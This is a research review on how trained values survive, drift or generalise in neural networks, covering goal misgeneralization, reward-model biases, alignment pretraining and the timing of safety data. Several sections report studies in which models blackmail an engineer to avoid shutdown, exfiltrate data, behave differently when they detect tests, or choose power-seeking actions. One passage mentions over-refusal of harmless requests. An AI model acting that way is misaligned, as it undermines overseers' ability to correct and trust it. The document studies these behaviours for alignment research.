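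Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found the opposite order, from specific to broad. They used a crosscoder, a tool that finds features (meaningful directions in a network's activity) across several training checkpoints at once, to see which ones appear, persist or vanish. They looked for features that helped models make verbs agree with their subjects. After a billion tokens of training, Pythia-1B relied partly on features for particular word fragments, such as "-ans". By 4 billion tokens, it had features for broader groups, such as plural nouns for people.

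In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for single languages later merged into features shared by several, which is more like coalescence than differentiation. Bayazit and colleagues interpreted the features by hand and caution that early ones are especially hard to interpret. Their results needn't contradict the others, because a model could separate nouns from verbs early on and still recognise plural nouns one word ending at a time.

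The most important finding for values may be that features kept changing after the model's accuracy levelled off. If a value depended on an early feature, it could lose its basis while the model's performance looked stable.

### When do the directions settle?

In the illustration, the value drifts only if the old directions rotate. Much of this movement seems to happen early in pretraining, at least for the vectors that represent individual words. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that within 10,000 steps, the distances between these vectors matched human ratings of word similarity almost as well as they did at the end of training. But these distances would stay the same if all the vectors rotated together, so they can't show whether the directions rotated.

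*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing the direction of each word's representation with its final direction. The similarity changed little at first, then rose suddenly and levelled off. A value learned before the rise would be more likely to drift than one learned after it.

Later training can change the representations again. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. The early layers stayed similar to those of the pretrained model, but similarity in the deepest layers fell to between about 0.25 and 0.49, where 1 means the same. The similarity measure, centered kernel alignment, ignores rotations, so even the early layers' representations may have rotated. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to track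 the directions of individual features as a network learns one task after another. This is closer to what is needed to answer the question about values.

The readout, the part of a language model that turns its last hidden activity into scores for possible next words, can also change during training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet". The checkpoint preferred "is" with its own readout, but preferred the correct "are" when they applied the final model's readout to the same hidden activity.

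The readout reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through Pythia's training. By then, linear probes could find information in the model's hidden activity that its answers did not yet reflect. He et al. also trained small models whose readouts learned at different speeds. When the readout learned faster, the model's answers reflected this information sooner, but its final performance changed little.

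The same could happen with values. If a model's answer to "Is it wrong to hurt a salmon?" changes during training, its concept of a salmon may have changed, or only the readout may have. Researchers could tell which by swapping readouts between checkpoints, as He and colleagues did.

### Training on eight classes instead of 1,000

The theory suggests that a coarse representation is an early, incomplete version of the fine one. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, May 2026) complicates this view. Mehta and Bonner trained networks on the same images with different labels. Some networks learned the usual 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Others learned between 2 and 64 broad classes, made by dividing the images along the main dimensions of an existing network's representations.

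The networks were compared with 4.7 million human judgements, in which about 12,000 people picked the odd one out of three pictures. A network trained on eight classes matched the human similarity structure better than the same kind of network trained on 1,000 classes, both overall and for 82% of the 1,854 objects tested. It also did better than every larger pretrained model in the comparison. Eight-class training still beat 1,000-class training when the eight-class network was trained on only about 1% of the images.

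The eight classes came from CLIP, a model trained on images with human-written text, so they may have carried human ideas of similarity into the new network. Mehta and Bonner therefore also made eight classes by hand, based on whether a thing is natural or artificial, small or large, and indoors or outdoors. Training on these classes worked slightly less well than training on the CLIP classes, but still matched human similarity judgments better than training on the 1,000 categories. Training on classes based on raw pixels gave a poor match to brain activity, so coarse classes alone do not ensure a good match.

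Mehta and Bonner kept only the main dimensions of the 1,000-class network and compared it with brain recordings. This did not reproduce the coarse network's results, and they conclude that coarse training organises the representation differently. If so, a network that moves from coarse to fine labels might have to rearrange what it has learned, and a value attached to the coarse representation could drift.

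But they trained the coarse and fine networks separately, and left training a single network on coarse concepts and then fine ones to future work. Stretcu, Platanios and colleagues had already trained single networks in this order in *Coarse-to-Fine Curriculum Learning* (2021). For example, a network might first learn to separate animals from objects, then start from those weights to learn to separate cats, dogs, cars and trucks. This improved accuracy, especially when there were many classes, so early coarse learning can help with later distinctions. They did not test whether the coarse directions stayed the same during the later training.

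### Is there a general direction for value?

A network might represent how good something is separately from what it is. If so, training could change the value the network assigns to a thing without changing its concept of that thing. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for something like this in Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They use "value" to mean the model's estimate of how likely its current approach is to succeed, which is narrower than an evaluative attitude.

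They used another model to help write 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They then took a paragraph written after the assistant had worked out the criterion, and subtracted the model's average activity before the paragraph met the criterion from its average activity afterwards. The resulting direction also worked for criteria they had not used to find it.

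The value direction also tracked confidence in other tasks. Activity along it was higher when the model judged its answer to a maths problem correct, and higher for working code than for scrambled code. When Jiang and colleagues pushed the model's activity towards high value, the model went back to correct itself less often, and pushing towards low value had the opposite effect.

To see how preference training affects this direction, they used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to choose one particular word from a list. Before training, the preferred word had the highest value on the list in 21% of trials, which is about chance. After training, it did in 36.2%. The preferred word's value also rose in ordinary sentences, roughly 25 times as much as the values of other words. When they asked the trained models to use their preferred words as names in code, the models wrote fewer comments,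 as they did when pushed towards high value.

So preference training can link an arbitrary word to a direction that the model also uses in maths and programming. This is some evidence that the model has a general evaluative signal not tied to any one concept. But the signal seems to be about the model's own performance. The preferred word gained value when the assistant wrote it, not when it appeared in the user's list, and raising a word's value in the user's list did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues therefore interpret the direction as confidence in the assistant's own course, not as the desirability of the word.

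By contrast, when Gilg and colleagues steered a model along their preference direction, they changed which task it chose. A model may therefore represent what it favours and how well it is doing in partly different ways. In nearly two-thirds of trials after training, the preferred word did not score highest on the value axis, so the axis can't fully capture what the model had learned to prefer. Jiang and colleagues also note that they built the axis from one artificial kind of conversation and focused on a single model.

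None of the 50 preferences involved a concept that later split. The nearest case is a larger model that other researchers had trained on invented documents to recognise prompts mentioning "Wood Labs" as tests. They had then trained it to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its code during tests but not in ordinary use. Jiang and colleagues found a value axis for this model too. Test prompts and ordinary prompts had about the same value on this axis before the training, but test prompts had a clearly higher value afterwards.

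Two kinds of prompt had the same value at first, but different values after the model learned to distinguish them. However, the training also gave the model different things to do in each case, and tests may have had a clearer standard of success, so the result can't show what would have happened if the model had learned only the distinction.

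## When a concept splits in two, which part does a model's trained value follow?

When two features always occur together in training, a network can attach a value to either one, and its behaviour will look the same either way until it encounters a case with only one of them. The network often attaches the value to the feature that is easier to learn, even if the developers intended the other. Developers can change this by training on examples that have only one of the features, and perhaps by telling the model what a behaviour is for.

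### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known case comes from a simple video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that started at the left of each level and had to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

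This is called goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but its goal does not. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it wasn't completely indifferent to the coin. Three other experiments, all in mazes, had similar results.

| What went together in training | What the agent pursued afterwards |
|---|---|
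| The coin and the right-hand end | The right-hand end |
| Cheese and the upper right corner | The corner |
| The colour yellow and the shape of a line | A yellow gem over a red line, 89% of the time |
| Collecting keys and opening chests, with keys scarce | Every key, even when there were twice as many keys as chests |

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the real goal or come up more often. Keys are an example of the second kind, because the agent encounters them more often than it earns a reward.

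Different parts of one agent can also end up with different substitutes. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, whose estimates of future reward guided the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood just left of the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept going right all 114 times it got there. Whether the agent appears to value being at the wall or moving right therefore depends on whether we look at its critic or its behavior.

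All of these games separated the features in the environment, but the network may not have represented them as separate concepts. Langosco and colleagues didn't test whether the network could already distinguish a coin from a wall.

### How many separating examples does it take?

Sometimes very few training examples that separate the two parts are enough to change which one the agent follows. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin was always somewhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. More variation was needed in the maze with cheese. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

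Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare examples can fail to teach an agent the right goal. Suppose that reaching the cheese earns 1, and that the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner earns about 0.99 on average, while a perfect agent earns 1. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the optimum, it may produce the agent that always goes to the corner. The paper proves more generally that if the cases that separate the two goals are no more common than the shortfall allowed in training, some agent with the wrong goal will count as good enough.

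Their remedy is to train the agent on the cases where it does worst compared with what was possible. The regret of a policy π in a maze θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. For the agent that always goes to the corner, regret is 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is somewhere else. A second process that searches for mazes with high regret will therefore keep presenting mazes with the cheese elsewhere, until the agent learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum will also pursue the true goal nearly optimally in any mix of the mazes covered by the search.

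In their experiments, ordinary training on random mazes produced an agent that sought the corner unless the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of the mazes. In another game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. The best regret-based method worked in all three of their games even when only one maze in 100,000 separated the goals. But it used an algorithm that calculated the best possible score for each maze, which is seldom available outside games like these. When the same method estimated that score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

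All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the cases that distinguish the two concepts, which is easy to arrange for cheese but not for the girl's clouds.

### Keeping both candidates open

In Armstrong's concept extrapolation, a system keeps several interpretations of a goal open and chooses between them later. Franklin and colleagues consider it essential that the system keep learning after deployment. Two groups have tested methods of this kind, and both use unlabelled examples from the new situation to find which features can separate.

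Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate theirs with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could get every training picture right by looking at the animal or by looking at the background. Their network has two output heads, and both must label the training pictures correctly. The method also shows the heads new, unlabelled pictures, in which some cows stand on sand, and penalises the mutual information between their answers:

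D(p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂))

Here ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two heads' answers, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also uses. The penalty is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Rewarding disagreement wouldn't work as well, because one head could rely on the same feature as the other and give the opposite answer on every new picture.

A person then labels a few pictures on which the heads disagree, and the method keeps the head that gets more of them right. In one test, the training photographs always showed water birds on water and land birds on land. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 82.4% with this method and 34.8% with an ordinary pair of networks. Choosing the better network of the ordinary pair raised accuracy only to 36.0%, since labels help little if every candidate has learned the background.

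In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied concept extrapolation to the coin itself, using a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward. From the images it produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one picture for each and picked the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of that goal as the reward.

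| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both candidates, with no human choice | 65.42% |
| Pursues the coin after the human choice | 71.70% |

The paper presents the CoinRun problem as solved, which seems too strong when the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Some of those levels may be hard. A comparison with an agent rewarded for randomly placed coins would have shown how many, but Armstrong and colleagues don't report one. The improved agents, unlike the standard agent, had also practiced on the new kind of level. Still, one level gives better evidence of a changed goal than the averages do. In it, the improved agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent stayed at the right-hand wall and kept jumping.

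In both methods, the old training doesn't determine which part should keep the value. A person decides, and the algorithm makes the decision cheap.

### Does a stated reason settle which part is meant?

Language model developers can also try to explain what a behaviour is for. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They placed models in fictional dilemmas where a model could pursue its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

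Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, such as one for sending emails. Good behaviour had therefore gone together with chatting, and it did not fully extend to situations in which the model acted on its own. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the chats, misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell somewhat faster during training, even though the model never needed the tools. The AI's name also made a difference in one dilemma, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often if the AI in the story was not called Claude.

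Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the test dilemmas, in which the AI always behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, it fell to about 3%. They then tried conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these worked as well as 85 million tokens of the dilemmas with ethical discussion, reducing misbehaviour to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated audit, so its improvement wasn't limited to the test dilemmas.

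These sets of examples also differed in ways other than the reasons they gave. To get responses that discussed ethics, the researchers temporarily instructed the model to be honest, open and respectful of rules, which could have improved its answers in other ways. For the advice, a final step rewrote each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Misbehaviour was 19% without that step, but the rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it.

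Models can also learn reasons from documents. In another experiment, training on texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to address blackmail. But the trained model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Some of what it had learned about Claude's values apparently applied more to a character called Claude than to the model itself.

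### A stated rule and an irrelevant sentence

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) provide a cleaner comparison with a much simpler experiment. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, they fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 150 maths problems whose solutions ended with the answer in a box. These examples were equally consistent with boxing only maths answers and with boxing all answers. They then asked the model about gifts, food, facts and technical problems to see which habit it had learned.

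| First sentence of every training solution | Non-maths answers in a box |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other neutral sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

The sentence about a larger set of problems doesn't mention boxes, but it produced 52 of the 84 percentage points that the statement added. It should have had no effect if, as the first two rows suggest, the examples leave open what boxing applies to and the statement specifies it. De la Fuente and Conmy say that they can't explain this.

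The sentence itself may have become the cue. Every boxed answer in training came after it, so a model that begins a reply about gifts with the same sentence may then box the answer. But the other neutral sentences were in the same position and did much less. De la Fuente and Conmy suggest that the phrase "set of problems" may lead the model to treat any question as a problem that needs a formatted answer. If so, the model still boxes only the answers to problems, but its concept of a problem has widened to include questions about gifts. A researcher who looked only at the boxes couldn't tell whether the concept had widened or the habit had moved to a new concept.

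The statement about boxing seems to have its own effect. In a related model, it worked about equally well (95.6%) when it appeared anywhere in the first five sentences. It also worked (97.4%) when the researchers excluded the boxed answers from what the model learned to produce. However, the statement is only a rule for when to box an answer and gives no reason for doing so.

The same researchers came closer to testing the effect of reasons in an experiment on advice about animals. GPT-4.1 wrote two versions of each answer, which recommended the same action for different reasons. For example, both versions of one answer advised moving a harmless spider outdoors, one because spiders may be able to suffer and the other to avoid a mess. Models trained on the first kind of answer expressed more concern for animals in reply to 200 new questions, including some about shrimp and crabs. They did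 not bring up animals when answering questions about programming.

This shows that two models can learn the same recommendations and still differ in what they express about new cases. But the score measured expressed concern, which had been deliberately removed from the answers used to train the second model. A better test would use cases where the two reasons favour different actions, such as a spider that is messier to move than to kill.

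In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents before fine-tuning it on examples of the behaviour they wanted. In the version that de la Fuente and Conmy retested, the examples applied a philosophy of impermanence, which should discourage a model from acting in its own interest. The model trained on both the documents and the examples misbehaved in 4.3% of trials across two fictional scenarios, compared with 12.3% for a model trained on the examples alone. All of the improvement came from the scenario about exfiltration, or moving data out without permission, where misbehaviour fell from 20% to zero. In the scenario about murder, misbehaviour rose from 4.7% to 8.7%, though the rise may be due to chance. The examples already contained reasoning based on the philosophy, so the comparison measures the effect of adding the documents, not the effect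 of giving reasons in general.

### Can a model learn an attitude that nobody states?

Models can also pick up a broad attitude from examples that rarely mention it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes a person's reactions, memories, explanations and ways of coping. They trained ten language models on about 340 short first-person reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each training set expressed the belief that one is worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

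The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six replies to each situation, one for each belief. They looked only at kinds of response that the training hadn't covered, such as coping and explaining why something happened. Before training, the models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, as expected by chance. After training, they chose the reply for the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often.

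A general shift towards negative or positive answers explains only part of this. Among replies that matched the training's positive or negative tone, the models picked the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 33% for an even split. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

The beliefs also affected other tasks. Models trained to react as if incapable knew about as many facts as models trained to react as if capable. But when "I don't know" was an available answer, the first group chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the second on questions that both could answer correctly.

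These models generalised widely from examples alone, whereas the model trained on boxed maths answers mostly did not. A likely reason is that the late bus and the other events had little in common except the belief behind the reactions, while the maths problems shared an obvious narrow feature that the model could tie the habit to. If so, varied examples can partly replace a stated reason, because they leave fewer narrow features for the model to tie a value to.

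The models may also have learned something cruder than Beck's theory suggests, since what they learned depended little on the situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted one model's preference for each reply after a neutral prompt, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief over similar ones. The model may have acquired a general preference for certain kinds of reply rather than a belief that it applied to each event.

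### What would a direct test look like?

A trained value can hold up on a test without extending much further. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But they found that in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. Their more successful methods show that training can generalise better, but not that it usually does. Stated motives may also matter less once reinforcement learning rewards behaviour that conflicts with them.

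These experiments show how far a value spreads to new cases, but the model may have been able to distinguish those cases all along. None of the experiments trains a value, refines the concept behind it through later training, and then measures both.

The study by Wu and colleagues suggests one way to run the missing experiment. When they trained models on reactions that come from the belief of being unlovable, choices of "unlovable" rose by 9.5 points, but choices of "worthless" rose by 13.7. Clinicians who sorted the negative replies also confused these two beliefs most often. If a probe showed that a model barely separates them, researchers could train it on the reactions and then make two copies. They would teach the first copy the difference with neutral text that expresses neither belief, and train the second on unrelated text to measure how much the attitude fades anyway. They would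 also need to check with the probe that the first copy had learned to separate the beliefs. If the attitude followed only the concept of being unlovable, choices of "worthless" should fall further in the first copy than in the second. If it carried over to both concepts, choices of both should stay about as high as in the second copy.

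## Do preferences formed in pretraining survive post-training?

Preferences formed in pretraining often survive post-training, though usually in a weaker form. The best evidence comes from three controlled studies published in early 2026. One compared reward models built on different language models. The other two pretrained language models from scratch, varying either the training text about AI or the point in training when safety lessons were introduced.

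### Freedom or love?

A reward model may keep some of the leanings of the language model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looks for such leanings in ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2.

Their method works because a reward model can score any answer, even a single word. The researchers ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", have the model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, and rank the tokens. Some of them had already tried this on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

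Christian and colleagues also tested whether this went beyond a single word. They used psychologists' lists of words about agency, or pursuing one's own goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, or relationships with others ("love", "friends"). They asked 27 versions of the question about the best thing and 27 about the worst, and calculated the median rank of each list's words. The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did for the best thing, and the reverse for the worst thing.

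The reversal is important because a model that simply gave some words high scores would rank them highly for both questions. Words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did show the same pattern for both questions, so those differences may not reflect values.

The two groups' averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which Christian and colleagues call a medium effect. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a rank drawn from the group that favours a kind of word would beat one drawn from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The preference is also relative, since even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

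The reward models all started from language models that had already had some post-training, which could have caused the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore checked how likely the language models themselves were to answer with each word. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

They also compared the two families' instruction-tuned models across the whole vocabulary. If p is the probability that a Gemma model gives a token and q the probability that a Llama model gives it, the token's score is

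½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor gives more weight to tokens that at least one of the two models might use, and the second measures how strongly the models disagree. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.01 and Llama gives it 0.40, the log difference is 3.7 and the score is 0.76. A nonsense token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a larger log difference, 6.9, but its score is almost zero. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

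A pretrained model that tends to predict the answer "Love" is only predicting text. When developers turn it into a reward model, the same tendency affects which answers get high scores, so it can become a preference that nobody chose.

### How much preference data does it take to remove the difference?

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings, and saved a copy of each every 1,000 steps. When the models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies, and levelled off about a third of the way through training. The Gemma model's scores rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama model's rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy".

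More data narrowed the final gap further, and roughly 100,000 comparisons closed it. This result comes from only two models, so it isn't a general threshold. In the run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing after perhaps 50,000 to 60,000, so it isn't clear why a somewhat larger set should close it. The larger set also came from a different collection, although Christian and colleagues found that the source of the data made little difference.

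In two other cases, the difference persisted. A reward model built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and still differed from the others after training on about 100,000 comparisons. A Llama and a Gemma reward model that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still differed strikingly. Those researchers used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the model's preferences too.

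The leanings may last because few of the comparisons used to train the reward model are relevant to them. Training on someone's preference for one explanation of a Python error over another should do little to change how the model ranks freedom and love. Christian and colleagues did not measure how many comparisons were relevant. They also cannot tell which part of pretraining caused the difference between Llama and Gemma, because the two differ in many ways.

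Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern with a different measure. They asked models what someone would say about a friend's bad cake, and used the answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing to balance the two. They followed these weights through eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models, two sets of human or synthetic feedback, and two training algorithms. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the algorithm. However, both starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the lasting differences may not come from pretraining.

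### What happens when a model reads about well-behaved AIs?

Researchers who control the pretraining text can test its effect directly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training text differed in its discussion of AI. Each was pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on 50 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

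The researchers then asked 4,174 questions about what an AI should do, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals against its developers' wishes. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current AI's goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

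| Text read in pretraining | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The model that read about well-behaved AIs did just as well on the other questions, so it hadn't merely memorised what to do in particular situations. But both sets of questions came from writing about AI safety and had the same format, so this is a fairly weak test of generalisation. Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text may have had no strong preference either way. In that case, the added documents gave it a preference instead of reversing a bad one.

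All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO on about 270,000 pairs of answers. On the covered questions, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 35% of the time, and the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose it 13% of the time. The gap had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 22, partly because the ordinary model improved and partly because the other model got slightly worse. When the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates after post-training were 34% and 9%.

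Tice and colleagues suggest that it got worse because the safety examples in post-training mostly covered toxic or dangerous requests from users, not AIs that deceive people or seek power. This would also help explain why the preference survived, since post-training neither reinforced it much nor discouraged it.

Before post-training, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs also scored lower than the ordinary model on questions about manipulative and callous personality traits, but post-training removed most of the differences between models on these traits.

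### Did early or late reading work better?

To test the effect of timing, Tice and colleagues trained more models that read the added documents only in midtraining, or only in a short final stage after it. The table shows how often the models made misaligned choices on the covered questions when they were not prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| When the model read the documents | Well-behaved AIs, before post-training | Well-behaved AIs, after | Misaligned AIs, before post-training | Misaligned AIs, after |
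|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| Short final stage only | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |
| Never | 45% | 35% | 45% | 35% |

Documents introduced late had the largest immediate effect, but post-training removed more of it. Among the models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, misaligned choices rose during post-training by 4 points when the documents were used throughout, by 18 when they were used only in midtraining, and by 14 when they were used only in the final stage.

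The advantage of training on the documents throughout could come from the amount of training rather than its timing. Those models were trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of the documents, and the others on only 0.5 billion. If early training made a preference more durable, we might also expect midtraining to do better than the final stage, but it did worse. Tice and colleagues did only one training run per condition, so some of these differences may be chance.

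The comparison is still useful to developers because they can add a short final training stage to an existing model. Such a stage, with less than a tenth of the documents, produced nearly the same result after post-training as training on the full set throughout.

### Why did bad examples sometimes help?

Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action less often after post-training (27% of the time) than the model trained only on ordinary text (35%). The models trained on the same kind of documents late chose it more often than either, at 45% and 46%.

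Tice and colleagues suggest that early bad examples may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. They cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, in which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. More 4chan text made the models more toxic, but it also made linear probes more accurate at separating toxic from harmless text. Steering the models' internal activity then reduced toxicity more effectively, as long as the share of 4chan text was not too high.

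Li and colleagues explain this in terms of entanglement, which they define as the largest overlap between a feature's direction and that of any other feature:

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other features j

Each v is a vector of length 1, so E is 0 when the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as one of them. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for medical language, pushing a model away from toxicity also damages its ability to write about medicine. In a toy network, a rare feature became less entangled as its frequency in the training data increased.

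If this explains Tice and colleagues' result, the early documents refined the model's concept of misaligned behaviour, and post-training then attached a negative value to the refined concept. The late documents may have taught the model to expect misaligned behaviour but come too late to refine the concept. But Tice and colleagues did not probe their models for such a concept, and Li and colleagues used prompting and steering rather than Tice and colleagues' kind of post-training.

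The model that read about misaligned AIs throughout became much less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of such documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, but they deliberately added multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so the model may have become better at answering the test instead of changing its preference.

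Stories about good AIs also did little. In two further experiments, midtraining on fiction with kind or principled AI characters worked much less well than midtraining on the documents about high-stakes choices. Kutasov and colleagues had more success by combining stories with documents about Claude's constitution, but their models were much more capable. Much of the text in Tice and colleagues' stories was also about plot and setting.

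### When should safety lessons begin?

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied more systematically when safety data was introduced. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain why the content was dangerous, and harmful requests followed by refusals. In some versions, they also inserted a special tag into harmful text. The models were trained on this data from the start, or after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and only on safe text until then. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout.

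Sam and colleagues measured how often the models complied with harmful requests after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after further training on school mathematics. They generated answers with ordinary sampling, which picks each token from the ten most likely, and with SafeBeam, which needs the tags. SafeBeam develops ten possible answers at once and discards the half with the highest predicted probability of continuing with the harmful-text tag.

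| Test | Safest starting point |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, after pretraining | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary sampling, after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary sampling, after mathematics training | About 20% |
| SafeBeam, at all three stages | 0% |
| SafeBeam, against attacks optimised to defeat each model | 20% or 60% |

After pretraining, the model that had read only safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling, presumably because it had learned too little about harmful requests to recognise them.

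Sam and colleagues conjecture that a middle start often worked best because the model had already formed stable representations of language and the world. It may then integrate safety lessons more deeply into those representations, making the lessons harder for later training to remove. Lessons that come too early may interfere with basic learning and leave only shallow rules. For example, a model might learn to refuse any request that contains the word "bomb", including one about the history of the Second World War. The results show little sign of such refusals, however, since the models with early lessons were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests.

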